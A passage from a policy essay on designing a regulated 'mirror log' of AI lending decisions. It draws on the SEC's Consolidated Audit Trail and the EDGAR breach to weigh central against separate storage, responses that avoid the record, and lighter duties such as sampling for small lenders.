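| Dispute over fees | Project design | Exchanges controlled the budget while brokers paid most of it |
| Names and social security numbers | Project design | The CAT can trace most customers without them |
| Long construction | Mostly project design | Competing exchanges had to agree on a joint system |
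| Attractive target for hackers | Central copying | Even without names, the records reveal many firms' trading |

The CAT also shows how a central copy comes to be used for new purposes. In *Government in the Dark*, SIFMA complains that the SEC relied on CAT data to support proposed rules while outsiders couldn't examine the data. The SEC told SIFMA that it wouldn't begin processing a request for related material for three years or more. Using the data to write better rules seems reasonable, but the custodian should then publish enough totals for others to check the reasoning.

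### One break-in, many companies

The American Securities Association called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", according to Randall. The objection is that a store holding many companies' records is worth more to a thief than any one company's log, so it attracts more capable attackers.

In 2016 hackers broke into another central system, the SEC's EDGAR, through which companies file their financial reports, and stole results that weren't yet public. The SEC later alleged that traders used the results to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. Even a company whose own computers were secure could have lost its results, because it had to send them to EDGAR.

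For an AI mirror log, suppose 50 banks each make 2 million decisions a day and the records last six years. One successful break-in could expose:

| Arrangement | Maximum exposed if the attacker can read the records |
|---|---|
| One central store | 219 billion records from 50 banks |
| A separate vault for each bank | 4.38 billion records from one bank |
| Salted commitments only | No loan details, but perhaps the number and timing of decisions |

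The second row applies only if the vaults don't share passwords, administrators or software with the same flaw. If they do, one attack could open all of them. The third row applies only if the secret values are kept somewhere else. If EDGAR had held only salted commitments until the companies published their results, the hackers would have had nothing to trade on, but EDGAR couldn't have done its job of publishing the reports.

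Separate vaults make it very unlikely that all the records leak, but they don't necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose every store has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. A central store then has a 1% chance of exposing everything. With 50 independent vaults, the chance of at least one break-in is about 39%, but usually only one bank's records leak. On average, 1% of all records are exposed each year either way.

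In practice, a central store and a small one wouldn't be equally likely to be breached. A central store attracts more attackers, but its operator can also afford better security than the operators of 50 small ones. It is hard to say in general which effect is stronger. The argument for central storage is weakest when the custodian doesn't need to search across banks, as with most individual complaints.

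Readers' computers are another weak point. Staff at the exchanges and the SEC can download CAT data, and the exchanges' security policies need only be "comparable" to those for the central system. An attacker may therefore find it easier to steal downloaded data from a reader's system than to break into the central one. SIFMA wants the SEC to revive parts of a 2020 proposal for tighter security. A custodian of AI logs could let investigators analyse records on the custodian's machines and take away only the results they need.

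### How people might respond to the log

A mirror log could change the behaviour it is meant to record. There is little direct evidence about AI logs, but there is some indirect evidence from other kinds of records.

*Recording less.* The instruction to shred minutes of the Post Office's calls about Horizon shows that people may try to get rid of records they might have to disclose. Banks might react to a mirror log in the same way, though this is conjecture, and they could easily do so by leaving optional fields blank. If officers explained 80% of their overrides before the log began and 20% afterwards, the custodian should ask why. The law can also make the most important fields compulsory, though officers may then just enter a stock phrase such as "reviewed, no concerns".

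*Moving decisions elsewhere.* The evidence for this is stronger. Since the J.P. Morgan case, in which employees discussed business over WhatsApp, the SEC has fined more than 100 firms for similar failures, with penalties totalling over $2 billion. Some of the J.P. Morgan employees may have used WhatsApp because it was convenient, so the cases don't prove that they wanted to avoid the record. Either way, their discussions are missing from the record an investigator would check.

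Firms don't have to report certain spoken orders and quotes on exchange floors to the CAT until July 2030. The exchanges wanted a permanent exemption, partly because of the cost. The SEC refused and rejected the idea that each floor trader would need a full-time employee just for reporting. None of this shows that firms moved trades to the floor to avoid the CAT.

A bank might label its AI system's output "advice" and say that a person makes every decision. This is conjecture, but the bank would have an obvious incentive to do so if the log covered only automated decisions. The rule should therefore cover any decision for which staff received the AI system's output. Comparing the log with refusal letters would help to detect decisions that the bank had kept out of the log.

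In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and would eventually become public. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after, and found that members prepared more carefully afterwards but also conformed more. The better preparation seemed to have the larger effect.

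A confidential loan log puts less pressure on people than a public transcript, and confirming a refusal is a different task from debating interest rates. Still, officers might plausibly check more carefully but write blander reasons. Software fills in the time, score and model version, so those fields are less open to this effect. An investigator should give less weight to free text that someone wrote knowing a regulator might read it.

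*Collecting data that nobody examines.* US banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, reported that law enforcement followed up a median of about 4% of the reports its surveyed banks filed. A figure this low suggests that many reports have little use, although the banks have an interest in showing that the system is wasteful, and officials may use a report without contacting the bank.

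The CAT has at least some demonstrated use. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, points to a $47 million front-running case that the SEC brought in December 2022. An investment firm employee allegedly told an associate about the firm's large trades in advance so that the associate could trade first, and SEC staff used CAT data to uncover the pattern. However, one such case is not enough to justify collecting data on 154 trillion events a year.

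A record in a mirror log can be worth keeping even if nobody reads it, just as a backup is worth keeping even if the disk never fails. The custodian still has to read a sample to check that the records are usable, as the faults in the Dutch gambling data show. Fields that neither investigators nor applicants ever use should be dropped, since they add risk without adding evidence.

### Limiting the burden on small operators

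A small lender may need the same software, legal advice and security checks as a large bank. Suppose connecting to the custodian costs every lender $50,000 a year. That is less than a hundredth of a cent per decision for the bank with 730 million decisions, but $1 per decision for a lender with 50,000. Charging by volume, as the CAT does with trades, makes the custodian's fees fairer but doesn't reduce the small lender's own costs.

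A size threshold would exempt many small firms at little cost. The SEC's separate rule for large traders applies to anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month. The SEC has asked whether to raise these thresholds fivefold. A broker can't see a customer's trades at other brokers, so it may not notice that the customer has passed the threshold. An AI operator could similarly stay under a threshold by dividing its decisions among subsidiaries, so the threshold should apply to the whole group.

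A company's size is also a poor measure of the harm its AI could do. A ten-person company whose software screens tenants for thousands of landlords could do more damage than a large retailer whose AI recommends shoes. The threshold should depend first on how seriously a decision can affect someone, and then on how many people it affects. A small firm in a high-risk field might get simpler duties instead of a complete exemption.

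*Sampling* is one such duty. The lender sends a commitment for every decision, and the custodian then chooses 1% of the records at random for full deposit. The custodian chooses only after receiving the commitments, because a lender that knew the sample in advance could take more care with those records. From a lender with 50,000 decisions a year, the custodian would receive about 500 full records, enough to find common faults. But each applicant's record has only a 1% chance of being held in full in the mirror log, so the lender should still send each applicant their own record.

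With *incident-only deposits*, the lender hands over full records only after a complaint, a serious error or a request from the regulator. Blue sheets already work roughly this way. The method is cheap and keeps most people's data out of the central store. However, the lender can change a record before depositing it, or decide that nothing serious enough has happened to require a deposit. Lodging commitments beforehand solves the problem of altered records, and letting applicants trigger a deposit themselves partly solves the problem of withheld ones.

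A software vendor that rents scoring models to small lenders could send the commitments for all its customers through one connection. This would spread the fixed cost and leave the custodian with far fewer connections to test. Each lender should still receive its own receipts. Otherwise, it would discover a broken connection only when an applicant complained.
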